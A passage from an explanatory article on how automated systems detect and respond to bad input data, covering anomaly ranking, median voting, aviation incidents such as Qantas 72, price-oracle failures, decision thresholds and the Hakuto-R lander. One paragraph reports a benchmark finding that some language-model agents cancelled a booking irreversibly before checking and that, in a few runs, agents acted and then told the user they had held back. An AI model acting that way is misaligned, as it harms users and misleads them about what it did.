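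The group replaced the alerts with a ranking. A program sorts the data by how unexpected they are, and reviewers start at the top and stop when the results no longer seem worth their time. In a three-month trial, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as with the manual inspection that had replaced the alerts, though Joshi and colleagues present this as a gain over the alerts themselves. Reviewers were also five times as fast as with a bare ranked list, so part of the gain came from the new interface. Only three people did the reviewing, and the speeds were measured over different periods, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

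Ranking inputs by how anomalous they are helps people because they can decide when to stop checking. An autonomous agent has to accept or reject each input, so it still needs a threshold.

### A test on electricity forecasts

EDF, France's largest electricity producer, also gives its experts a ranked list. Every day its systems forecast the next day's output, water flows, costs and other quantities, each as 48 half-hourly values. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for errors in these forecasts. It summarises each day in 20 figures, such as the highest value, the largest jump and the number of missing values. It scores each figure by how rare it is and how far it goes beyond past extremes, and a classifier combines the scores.

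The researchers tested the program on 6,931 days that experts had labelled, including 376 anomalies. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alerts that are real, averaged over all thresholds. The program scored 0.84 out of 1 on the main dataset, 0.59 on data from hydroelectric plants and 0.56 on data from thermal plants.

The choice of what to measure mattered more than the choice of detector. One standard detector scored 0.23 on the main dataset using the raw values and 0.68 using the 20 summary figures. The program also did worse on unfamiliar data. Its score fell by about a third when it was trained on the main dataset and tested on thermal plants, but the thermal plant set contained only 12 anomalies, so chance could have had a large effect.

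In daily use, most false alarms came from days that differed from the training data, but experts said the ranked report made their work more efficient. About 5% of the labelled days were anomalies, and Vautier and colleagues warn that the labelled data may not reflect how often anomalies occur in practice. If anomalies are rarer than that, a larger share of alerts will be false than the test suggests.

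Results from other time series need similar caution. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) found that a single line of code could solve 316 of the 367 series in a popular benchmark from Yahoo. A high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a detector can catch harder errors. On better benchmarks, simple methods have often beaten complex ones, according to the review of earlier work in *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025). *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) notes that surveys agree that no detector suits all data. A company therefore has to test several detectors on its own data, preferably with errors it has had before.

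### True values that look wrong and false ones that look normal

All these methods detect unusual values, and unusual values are often correct. In the flash crash of 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes. A trading program that rejected those prices as errors would have kept using old ones just when the market was changing fastest. In public health data, a sudden rise in hospital admissions may reflect an outbreak or a change in how hospitals record admissions, and Delphi's reviewers found both. At the security centre, 49% of alerts correctly identified the activity they were designed to detect, but there was a legitimate business reason for it.

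To judge whether an unusual value is wrong, one needs to know how often errors produce such a value as well as how often the world does:

odds that the value is wrong = p ÷ (1 − p) × (how often errors look like this ÷ how often true values look like this)

Suppose one price in 1,000 is wrong. A sudden fall of 10% appears in one in 100 wrong prices and one in 10,000 correct ones. The odds that such a price is wrong are about 1 to 10, so the fall is probably real. Now suppose a sudden drop to a thousandth of the previous level appears in one in 10 wrong prices, because someone has confused units or left out a factor, but in only one in 10 million correct ones. The odds that such a price is wrong are about 1,000 to 1. An ordinary z-score would flag both prices without showing which one to believe.

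Many false values look normal. Yesterday's price, for example, looks normal because it was the real price a day earlier. Kraishan's silent faults changed numbers by 20 to 60 percent, which would stand out in a stable series but not in one that often varies by that much.

Errors also stop looking unusual when they are common. Shankar and colleagues found that anomaly detection works poorly on data with frequent corruption, because the past data used for comparison contain the same errors. If a weather service sends temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius for a month before anyone notices, a detector that learns from recent data will treat those values as normal and may flag the first correct reading.

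## Comparing independent sources

A weather service that has been sending Fahrenheit for a month will still look wrong beside a second service that sends Celsius. Comparing sources can therefore catch errors that pass both a schema check and a statistical test, but only if the sources don't share those errors.

When two sources disagree, an agent can tell that something is wrong but not which source to use. If one service forecasts −5 °C and another 23 °C, the heating controller can only guess or stop. If a third forecasts −4 °C, the controller can reject the 23 °C forecast because the other two nearly agree.

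### The median and its guarantee

Correct measurements rarely match to the last digit, so a program can't simply count identical answers. It usually takes the median, the middle value when the readings stand in order. Suppose three sensors on an aircraft measure the same angle as 2.1°, 2.2° and 50.6°:

median = 2.2°

mean = (2.1 + 2.2 + 50.6) ÷ 3 = 18.3°

If the faulty sensor read 500° instead, the mean would rise to 168.1° and the median would still be 2.2°.

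The median stays within the range of the correct readings if fewer than half the sources are wrong. For example, if two of five sources are wrong, the median has two readings above it and two below. If it were higher than every correct reading, it and the two readings above it would all be wrong, but there are only two wrong readings. By the same argument, the median cannot be lower than every correct reading.

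This holds however large the errors are, even if someone chose them to do the most harm. But it assumes all the sources measure the same thing at the same time. It also gives little protection if the correct readings are far apart, because the wrong sources can then push the median from one end of that range to the other.

### Several computers that must agree

A single program that reads every source needs 2f + 1 sources to tolerate f wrong ones, so three are enough if one is wrong. More are needed when several computers must agree on a value and a faulty one may send different values to different recipients.

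Suppose computer A measures a pressure and sends it to B and C. B receives 2 from A, but C reports receiving 50. Either A sent two different values or C is passing on a false one, and B gets the same messages in both cases. If C is faulty, B should use the 2 it received from A. By the same reasoning, C should use the 50 it received directly if A sent that value. So if A is faulty, B and C can follow the same sensible rule and end up with different pressures.

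A fourth computer solves the problem. If A sends 2 to B, 2 to C and 50 to D, and these three share what they received, each of them holds the values 2, 2 and 50 and chooses 2. If A works and D is faulty, B and C each have two correct copies of A's value and one false copy. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that agreement in this setting requires at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f faulty ones. The limit does not apply if every message carries an unforgeable signature, because C could not then invent a message from A.

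Sensors that measure different things can also check one another, given a model of how the system moves. A train's speedometer, for example, helps to test its position readings. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014) showed in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* that such a method can never recover the system's true state if half or more of the sensors are corrupted, and the limit is often lower. The method can withstand q corrupted sensors only if every pair of possible states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

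A train with three position sensors and two speedometers can withstand only one corrupted sensor, even though two is fewer than half of five. Two trains that move at the same speed from different starting points differ only in the readings of their three position sensors, and three is more than 2q only if q, the number of corrupted sensors, is 1. If two position sensors agree on a false position, the speedometers can't show whether those two or the third is right. The basic result assumes an accurate model, readings without noise, and a fixed set of corrupted sensors.

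### What independence is worth

All these limits concern the number of wrong sources, so the benefit of voting depends on how often several are wrong at once. Let p be the chance that any one source is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two of three are wrong is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three independent sources each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03%, so voting makes a wrong result about 34 times less likely than relying on one source. Taking the median does slightly better, because when two readings err in opposite directions, the correct one is still in the middle.

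Suppose that a common-cause failure, one fault that makes all the sources wrong together, also occurs 0.2% of the time. The fault might come from a shared power supply, a shared supplier or the same mistake in every program. The next table gives the chance of a wrong majority with and without common-cause failures.

| Number of sources | Independent errors only | With common-cause failures |
|---|---|---|
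| 1 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.23% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.20% |

Three sources are now only about five times as reliable as one. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause, so adding two more sources hardly reduces that risk. An engineer would gain much more by halving the common-cause rate, even though it is only a fifth of the rate at which each source fails alone.

Adding sources also makes disagreements more frequent. If each of three independent sources is wrong about 1% of the time, at least one is wrong about 3% of the time. An agent that stops at every disagreement would stop that often, while an agent that takes the median can usually continue.

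### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people aboard dived twice without a command from its pilots. Three units supplied the aircraft's computers with flight data such as airspeed and altitude. Only one unit was faulty, and the computers compared all three, but false data still got through, as the ATSB report explains.

A false value for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, caused the dives. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The flight-control computers therefore push the nose down when the angle is too large.

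For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three units' values. They treated the angle of attack differently because of where its sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When an aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way, which makes the median wrong too. During a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, the two right-hand readings were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the unit that was giving the correct reading.

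Airbus responded by redesigning the method, which then worked as follows:

- The computers normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and limited how fast it could change.
- They compared all three readings 25 times a second. If sensor 1 or 2 was too far from the median, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If the difference lasted for more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight and used the other two.
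- When the 1.2 seconds ended, they took the average of sensors 1 and 2 again. For that one sample, they neither compared it with the median nor limited the change.

Airbus considered that the aircraft could rely on an old value for at most 1.2 seconds while manoeuvring, so the design required a new one at that point. This worked for a single short spike, which would be over by then, and for a lasting error, which led the computers to reject the unit. It failed if a first spike lasted less than a second and a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. The table shows the sequence that reproduced the first dive in Airbus's simulations.

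| Moment | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | about 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| During the first spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| After the first spike | about 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds after the first spike began | 50.6° | 2.3° | about 26° |

Sensor 3 was working, so the median would have stayed near 2.3° throughout.

The faulty unit began sending false values at 04:40:26 UTC. It marked its orientation data as invalid but sent the false angles of attack as valid. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the pilots received a stream of stall and overspeed warnings, most of them false. None of the messages included an instruction to switch off the unit's air data, the only action that could have prevented the dives.

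At 04:42:27 the computers moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10° to lower the nose. The aircraft pitched down to 8.4°, and for about two seconds the captain's control stick had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet before it began to climb back. Less than three minutes later, it lost 400 feet in a second, weaker dive. The crew landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, 50 minutes after the first dive.

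The first dive threw people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. The accident injured at least 110 passengers and nine of the crew. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

The flight-control computers pass the clean-data test, since they would have kept the aircraft level if all three readings had been correct. But the ATSB lists several simple checks that would have prevented or reduced the problem, including a range check on each reading. The computers switched off one of the two protections that lowered the nose only if the angle they used exceeded 30°. The false reading was 50.6°, but averaging reduced it to 26°, so both protections stayed on. A spike large enough to push the average above 30° would have switched one off and caused a weaker dive.

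Another possible check compares the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. In level flight the two are nearly equal. An angle of attack of 50° with the nose only slightly raised would mean the aircraft was falling steeply, and its altitude showed that it wasn't.

### Why the backup computers repeated the error

The A330 had three primary flight-control computers, each with two channels that did the same calculations and compared the results. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, which protects against a programmer's mistake. But both teams worked from the same specification, which contained the flaw.

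The two channels disagreed during the first dive because they had read the spikes at slightly different times. The system then transferred control of the elevators from computer 1 to computer 2, which followed the same rule and commanded the second dive. The redundancy limited the damage only after that dive, when further disagreements put the aircraft into a mode with only one of the two protections.

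Before the A330 entered service, Airbus had identified one way false angles could force the nose down. Two units would have to send similar wrong values at once, and Airbus calculated the chance of this as less than one in a billion per flight hour. That figure may well have been right, but one faulty unit was enough to cause the accident. Airbus had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that its method could handle them. In its experience, flights had very few spikes, if any, and the unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated, unflagged spikes as a possible failure. The ATSB (2011) notes that Airbus later added the lesson about patterns of false data to its guidance for designers.

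The comparison had nevertheless worked very well for years. The accident was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate within the limit that certification rules set for a failure of this severity. The same unit had produced similar errors for about 30 minutes in 2006 without affecting the aircraft's path. Investigators found only three cases of the fault in the units' 128 million hours of operation. The ATSB judged the flaw very unlikely to cause a crash.

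Airbus issued a new procedure for pilots eight days after the accident. When another Qantas A330 developed the fault on 27 December 2008, the crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus then changed the software. According to ATSB (2011), the computers still average sensors 1 and 2 but no longer hold an old value for 1.2 seconds. They also check each angle for repeated swings, and if a unit shows them, they reject that unit for the rest of the flight.

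### JetBlue Flight 1230

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The plane lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the records of US accident investigators. The crew diverted to Tampa.

The suspected cause of the dive was one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, known as ELACs. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's report, which identified ELAC 2 as the cause and said that the autopilot had stayed on. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, says that the dive lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred during a switch from one ELAC to another.

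In the JetBlue case, Airbus suspects that radiation corrupted data inside the flight-control computer. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a chip's memory or processor, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. This would make the case different from Qantas 72, where the false value came from a separate unit. A bit that flips inside the computer isn't strictly an upstream input. Comparing the sensors wouldn't reveal the error, because they could all be right while the computer worked with a wrong number.

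*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that the usual defence is to have several computers do the same calculation and vote on the result, because a particle normally affects only one of them. Daniels also describes a defence within a single computer, which he and his colleagues used for the landing gear of the Airbus A380. The program kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit inverted. If one copy changed, the program could restore it from the others. The inverted copy also helps to expose some faults that affect all three copies. If a fault set them all to zero, the two ordinary copies would still agree, but the inverted one would no longer match them.

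Daniels guesses that the A320's new software, version L104, added functions that the other computers didn't cross-check, and that the software lacked protection such as triple copies. This would explain how a software update could make an aircraft vulnerable to a hardware fault.

Airbus warned operators on 28 November 2025. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) put the number of affected jets at about 6,000. The same day, the European regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to modify or replace the affected computers before the next flight. It made a limited exception for flights to a repair base without passengers. Most jets could return to the previous software version. The concern was that a larger elevator movement might overload the aircraft's structure.

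The cause is still unconfirmed, and the investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026. In their preliminary report, the investigators call the ELAC software's design a "possible contributing factor". EASA used the same phrase about a malfunction of the computer in a directive it proposed in 2026.

Experts have also disputed the kind of radiation. Airbus blamed "intense solar radiation", but Clive Dyer of the University of Surrey says in Space.com's *Struck by a cosmic ray* that solar radiation was unremarkable that day. He thinks a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely. The Belgian space-weather centre SIDC agrees, noting in *Single Event Upset* that no burst of solar protons was under way in late October. It also reports that Airbus settled on radiation by ruling out other explanations in a simulator, which is weaker evidence than finding the flipped bit.

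Dyer suspects that a particle was involved in the Qantas accident too. The ATSB found too little evidence to decide, contrary to SIDC's statement that the ATSB considered this extremely unlikely.

Dyer and SIDC have the better case on the solar question, since radiation measurements from that day support them. The answer matters little for the repair, because both kinds of particle flip bits in the same way, but it does matter for redundancy. Cosmic rays strike computers one at a time and roughly at random, while a solar storm raises the error rate of every computer in the area at once. If p rises tenfold, the chance that two of three computers are wrong rises about a hundredfold, because it depends on p².

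A storm on 11 November 2025, before the software fix, raised radiation at flight altitudes to nearly ten times the normal level, according to SIDC. ESA's *When the Sun disrupts aviation* (2025) says that no major effects on aviation had been reported. The lack of reports is reassuring about aircraft in general but is weak evidence about the cause of the JetBlue dive, because an upset that had occurred only once in normal conditions might easily not recur during a short storm.

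### Price feeds with a common origin

Financial programs can take the median of several price feeds, but the feeds may have a common origin. Suppose a lending program reads five feeds, and three of them resell the price from a single exchange. If that exchange and the other two sources are each wrong 1% of the time, independently of one another, the median is wrong at least 1% of the time. If the program counts the three resellers as one source, it has three independent votes, and the risk falls to about 0.03%.

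Delay can also make several feeds wrong at the same time. If a token falls from $100 to $90 and two of three feeds are ten minutes old, the median is still $100 because the two stale feeds outvote the correct one. This resembles the A340 test flight, where two sensors shared an error because of their location. A program should therefore discard stale prices before taking the median, though this may leave too few for a vote.

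A second source helps only if it doesn't share the step where the error enters. Moonwell's settings left out the dollar price of ether, so its oracle reported a cbETH price of $1.12. A second oracle with the same settings would have reported the same price. A direct dollar price for cbETH from another provider would have exposed the mistake, even if both providers collected their data from the same exchanges. But if one of those exchanges had supplied a false price, a second provider using the same exchanges would not have helped, and only data from a different exchange would have.

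### Web pages that copy one another

A language-model agent that finds the same figure on five web pages may have found only one independent source, if four of the pages copied the fifth. Querying the same database three times also gives the agent only one source.

Suppose two websites each get 1% of companies' founding dates wrong, and a mistake is equally likely to produce any of 100 false dates. If the sites work independently, the chance that both give the same false date is

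0.01 × 0.01 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

If one site copies the other, the chance that both give the wrong date is 1 in 100, so their agreement adds nothing to the evidence from the first site. Agreement between independent sites is very strong evidence that a date is right.

Shared errors are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. With the same numbers, two independent sites would both give the correct date about 98% of the time, compared with 99% if one had copied the other, so a shared correct date is almost no evidence either way. A shared false date is 10,000 times as likely if one site copied the other. An agent or its designer can therefore look for pages that repeat the same known mistake, as well as pages that have identical wording or cite the same press release. If the origin of several pages remains unclear, it is safer to count them as one source.

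Breaking news is difficult to cross-check because outlets copy reports before anyone has confirmed them. After the false Associated Press tweet of 2013, a trading program that waited for a second report would have been safe only if the second organisation had checked the story itself. A headline such as "White House explosions, AP reports" would have looked like confirmation while adding no evidence. A statement from the White House would have been much better evidence, because the hackers who controlled the agency's account did not control that source.

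## Fallbacks, halts and the cost of rejecting true data

A range check, a statistical test or a second source can show that a reading is doubtful, but the agent still has to decide what to do. Suppose the heating controller receives a forecast low of 23 °C after a week of frost, and a check flags it. The controller has five options besides using the figure.

| Response | What the heating controller does | When it is safe |
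|---|---|---|
| Hold the last good value | Uses yesterday's forecast of −4 °C | The true value can't have changed much since |
| Switch source | Asks a second weather service | The second source works and doesn't share the fault |
| Take a smaller or reversible action | Runs the boiler on low for an hour, then checks again | The step does little harm whether the reading is right or wrong |
| Halt | Leaves the boiler off until a believable forecast arrives | Nothing gets worse while the agent waits |
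| Ask a person | Sends the owner a message | Someone who knows more can answer in time |

The controller could protect the pipe by using yesterday's forecast, checking a second service or running gentle heat for an hour. Halting wouldn't protect it, because the house keeps getting colder just as fast while the controller waits. A message to the owner helps only if the owner reads it before the pipe bursts.

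### Holding an old value

An old value is safe to use for as long as the true one can't have moved far from it:

longest safe hold = largest harmless error ÷ fastest likely change

A controller can hold an old reading of a water tank's level for five minutes if the level never changes by more than 2 cm a minute and an error of 10 cm does no harm. The computers on Qantas Flight 72 held an old angle reading for only 1.2 seconds, because an aircraft's angle can change quickly. Cloudflare could end its outage with an earlier feature file because a list that is a few hours old still works.

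The lending platform Venus Protocol kept using an outdated price for the cryptocurrency LUNA during its collapse in May 2022. Venus took the price from Chainlink, a widely used price oracle. Venus later explained that the price reached a preset floor at about 09:20 UTC on 12 May and Chainlink suspended the feed, leaving $0.107 as the latest value. Venus continued lending against LUNA at $0.107 while the market price fell to about $0.01.

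Two accounts deposited 230 million LUNA and borrowed about $13.5 million, according to a Venus statement quoted in The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022). Their deposit was worth more than $24 million at the frozen price but about $2.3 million at the market price, so they had no reason to repay. The Venus team noticed the price gap four hours after the feed stopped and paused the whole platform about two hours later. By then the shortfall had reached about $14.2 million.

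The frozen price had been roughly right when Chainlink published it, so a range check would probably have passed it, but a limit on its age would have caught it. Venus Protocol later planned an alert for any feed that stops updating or differs too much from the market, a backup feed to take over, and a pause on lending in the affected token if no backup is available.

### Switching to a backup

A second feed can fail too, and a backup that rarely runs may have faults that nobody has noticed. The engineer Jacob Gabrielson explains in Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* why the company almost never uses such backups, and describes an outage that one caused around 2001.

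Amazon's website began showing a delivery speed beside every product. The speeds came from a supply-chain database that couldn't keep up with the requests, so engineers gave each web server a cache, a local store of recent answers. If its cache failed, a server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which relied on the same database, stopped working too. If the servers hadn't been set up to query the database directly, customers would have seen pages without delivery speeds.

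The caches existed because the database lacked capacity, so it was a poor backup for them. A test in which one cache failed would not have revealed the problem. Gabrielson advises engineers to make the main source more reliable first, because Amazon has found that this usually helps more than a rarely used backup. If a backup is essential, they should use both sources all the time, for example by choosing between their answers at random, so that a fault in either shows up during normal operation. The heating controller could do this by alternating between two weather services.

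Gabrielson writes about sources that stop responding, but a source that sends false values can cause the same overload. If a thousand agents share a check that rejects their usual source, they will all turn to the backup at once, even if the check is mistaken and the usual source was fine.

### Actions that an agent can undo

When neither an old value nor another source is good enough, an agent can often reduce the harm by taking a smaller step first. The haulage company's purchasing agent, unsure about Stoke's diesel price, could send one lorry and check the price at the pump before sending the rest.

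The order of steps also matters. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a travel-booking agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. A careful agent checks that a suitable seat is available before cancelling. Several of the language-model agents tested cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and left the user with no flight.

*AgentAbstain* contains 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs by a single change, such as a broken tool or two contradictory records, which means the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average score across all models was about 56% when a tool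 had failed, but only 28% when evidence conflicted.

Agents were no more cautious when an action would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that called for such an action and 61.8% of those that asked only for information. Where the problem became apparent only during the task, 74% of failures occurred after the agent had received the evidence in a tool result. In 2.6% of runs where the agent should have held back, it went ahead and then told the user that it had held back.

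Newer models aren't necessarily more careful. Liu and colleagues found that recent Claude and Gemini models held back correctly more often than their predecessors, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families had become better at completing tasks and worse at holding back. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little.

A developer can therefore put the safeguard in ordinary code that runs before the action. Liu and colleagues cite a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that blocks a tool call if the instructions are incomplete, the facts are unverified or the agent's authority is unclear. The agent must then ask the user, verify the facts or hand the task over. In the flight example, the checkpoint would block the cancellation until a search had found a seat.

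### Halting and asking for help

Self-driving cars combine two of the responses. They generally stop when they cannot determine what to do and contact a remote operator for help, according to Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University (Fortune, 2025). This works well if only one car has this problem and it is on a quiet street.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask an operator to confirm that it is safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the requests spiked and formed a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion on already jammed streets. The county's transport authority, SFCTA,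 reported that Waymo told a city hearing the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a team of operators can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives 5. If a blackout raises this to 40, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes for an answer. The operators could easily handle a request from one car, but a blackout causes hundreds of cars to request help at the same time.

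Koopman called the episode a failure of operational management and saw no sign of a fault in the cars' software. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests in its early days, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The company's remedy is to send the cars information about regional outages so that they can proceed more decisively at a dark traffic light. This is better than hiring operators for the worst day of the year, because knowing that the power is out resolves most of the uncertainty.

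The episode also shows that some ways of halting are better than others. A taxi waiting in a junction for an answer blocks traffic and emergency vehicles. When Waymo suspended its service that evening, it told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups.

### When to act on a doubtful reading

All these responses have a cost if the reading was true after all. Let p be the probability that a particular reading is wrong, given everything the agent knows, including that a check has flagged it. Let L be the loss from acting on the reading if it is wrong, and C the cost of ignoring it if it is true. On average,

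- acting on the reading loses p · L
- ignoring it loses (1 − p) · C

Acting is better when p · L < (1 − p) · C. Moving all the terms with p to one side gives p · (C + L) < C, so the agent should act only if

p < C ÷ (C + L)

If acting on a wrong reading would do 100 units of harm and ignoring a true one would do 1, the agent should ignore the reading when the probability that it is wrong exceeds 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. If ignoring a true reading would also do 100 units of harm, the threshold rises to 100 ÷ 200, or 50%, and the agent should act on the reading unless it is more likely wrong than right.

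The same doubtful reading can therefore justify opposite decisions, depending on C. In the earlier example, the odds that a sudden 10% price fall was an error were about 1 to 10, so p is about 9%. Acting on the reading loses about 9 on average. Ignoring it loses about 0.9 if C is 1, and about 91 if C is 100.

Rules of this kind go back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field that grew from it, which studies when a program should decline to make a prediction. In Chow's version, the penalty for declining is the same whatever the correct answer is. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, the program should answer only when it is more than 80% sure.

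The rule for p above makes a different assumption, that ignoring a wrong reading costs nothing. This is often false, because the agent has to do something instead, and a halt or an old value can do harm too. Let H be the loss from ignoring the reading when it is wrong. The average loss from ignoring it is then p · H + (1 − p) · C, and as long as H is smaller than L, the agent should act if

p < C ÷ (C + L − H)

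With L and C both at 100 and H at 80, the threshold rises from 50% to 83%. If H is as large as L, acting is never worse than halting, however doubtful the reading. An aircraft in flight is close to this case if the only alternative to using a doubtful reading is to stop flying, so its designers provide other sources instead of a halt. When H equals C, the formula reduces to C ÷ L, which is Chow's rule.

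Estimating p is harder. Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes exact probabilities as impossible to obtain in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule did poorly when the estimates were far off.

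An agent doesn't need the exact probability, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. This is much harder to establish at a threshold of 1% than at 50%, so the rule is least reliable for the agents that most need to be cautious, because their thresholds are the lowest. A source that is wrong 1% of the time would still deliver 300 correct readings in a row about once in 20 attempts, so even a record that long doesn't prove that p is below 1%.

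A single threshold can also suit some situations but not others. Hendrickx and colleagues note that it relies on the program's confidence being equally accurate everywhere, and that separate thresholds for different regions of the data can work better. They also distinguish doubt about an ambiguous case from doubt about an unfamiliar one. A broken sensor can produce unfamiliar data, but so can a working sensor in a place that neither training nor testing covered.

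### The Hakuto-R lunar lander

The Hakuto-R lander, built by the Tokyo company ispace, made its descent on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. It estimated its altitude with an inertial unit, which tracks movement by measuring acceleration, and corrected the estimate with a laser rangefinder pointed at the ground. ispace's executives said at a briefing covered by SpaceNews that the two instruments' readings had agreed well early in the descent.

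When the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, the ground dropped by about 3 km and the measured altitude rose by the same amount. To protect the lander from a broken sensor, the software had a filter that rejected any measurement too far from its altitude estimate. The filter rejected the jump and, according to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), blocked the rangefinder's data from then on.

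The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown, with an estimated altitude of zero. It was actually about 5 km above the surface and would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground at that speed. It kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, then fell and hit the surface at more than 100 metres per second.

The rangefinder's readings were accurate throughout, so by the clean-data test the fault lay in the lander's policy, which included the filter. The guidance program worked well, but the filter, a safeguard inside the lander, had given it a false altitude.

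The decision rule helps explain why the filter was a poor choice for this landing. Acting on a false altitude or ignoring a true one could destroy the lander, so C was about as large as L, and the software should have rejected the reading only if it was more likely wrong than right.

A change of landing site also changed p. ispace originally planned to land in Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, where a sudden rise of 3 km would almost certainly have meant a broken sensor. After its main design review in February 2021, it moved the landing to Atlas Crater to make the mission more useful to itself and its customers. On the new route, a working sensor was bound to report a jump at the crater's rim. The company concluded that its simulations had not adequately represented the terrain along the route. Draper, an American engineering company, supplied the software, but ispace accepted the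 blame because it had set the requirements.

A better filter could have used a map to predict the jump. It could also have let the software start using the rangefinder again after rejecting it. Once the software ignored the rangefinder, nothing corrected the estimate, so the gap could not close and every later reading would have looked just as wrong. A broken sensor is unlikely to give readings that fall smoothly in step with the lander's descent, so after several seconds of such readings, the software could have reset its estimate to match them. This would carry some risk, because a sensor with a constant error also gives smooth readings.

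The lander kept descending after its estimated altitude reached zero, which was one more sign that the estimate was wrong. By then, however, it may have had too little fuel left to use that information.

### The Aave liquidations of March 2026

Aave is a lending platform that liquidates loans in much the same way as Moonwell. One of the tokens it accepts as collateral, wstETH, represents ether on deposit together with the rewards it earns, so its value slowly rises. If an attacker could make the exchange rate between wstETH and ether jump, they could borrow far more than their tokens were worth. Aave therefore limits how fast the rate can grow. If the reported rate is above a calculated cap, Aave's programs use the cap instead:

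cap = reference rate + growth allowance for the time since the reference date

On 10 March 2026 an automated program run by Chaos Labs, a company that managed risk for Aave, updated the reference rate and its date. The arithmetic comes from *Post-Mortem*, the company's report on Aave's forum. The program calculated that the reference rate should be 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier. But the old reference was 1.1572, and Aave's code allowed an increase of at most 3% every three days:

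1.1572 × 1.03 = 1.1919

The date had no such limit, so it moved all the way to seven days earlier. Aave's programs therefore treated 1.1919 as the previous week's rate and added a week's growth:

1.1919 + 0.0020 = 1.1939

The true rate was about 1.2289, so the cap was 2.85% too low. With the intended reference of 1.2282, the cap would have been about 1.2303, just above the true rate, and would have had no effect.

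An error of 2.85% can trigger the liquidation of a borrower near the limit. If the platform liquidates loans that exceed 95% of the collateral's value, a borrower with 100 wstETH, worth 122.9 ether, can safely owe 115 ether. At the capped rate, the collateral is valued at only 119.4 ether and the limit falls to 113.4, so bots can repay part of the loan and take the borrower's tokens at a discount.

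Bots liquidated about 10,938 wstETH, worth some $26 million, across 34 accounts. The borrowers bore the loss, and the platform had no bad debt because the collateral was worth more than its programs calculated. The bots gained 0.035 ether per token, the difference between the true rate and the cap. This comes to about 383 ether, close to the 382 that *Post-Mortem* gives. Liquidation bonuses and fees brought the total to about 499 ether. Aave recovered roughly 154 of this, and Chaos Labs proposed that the platform's treasury cover the rest of the borrowers' losses.

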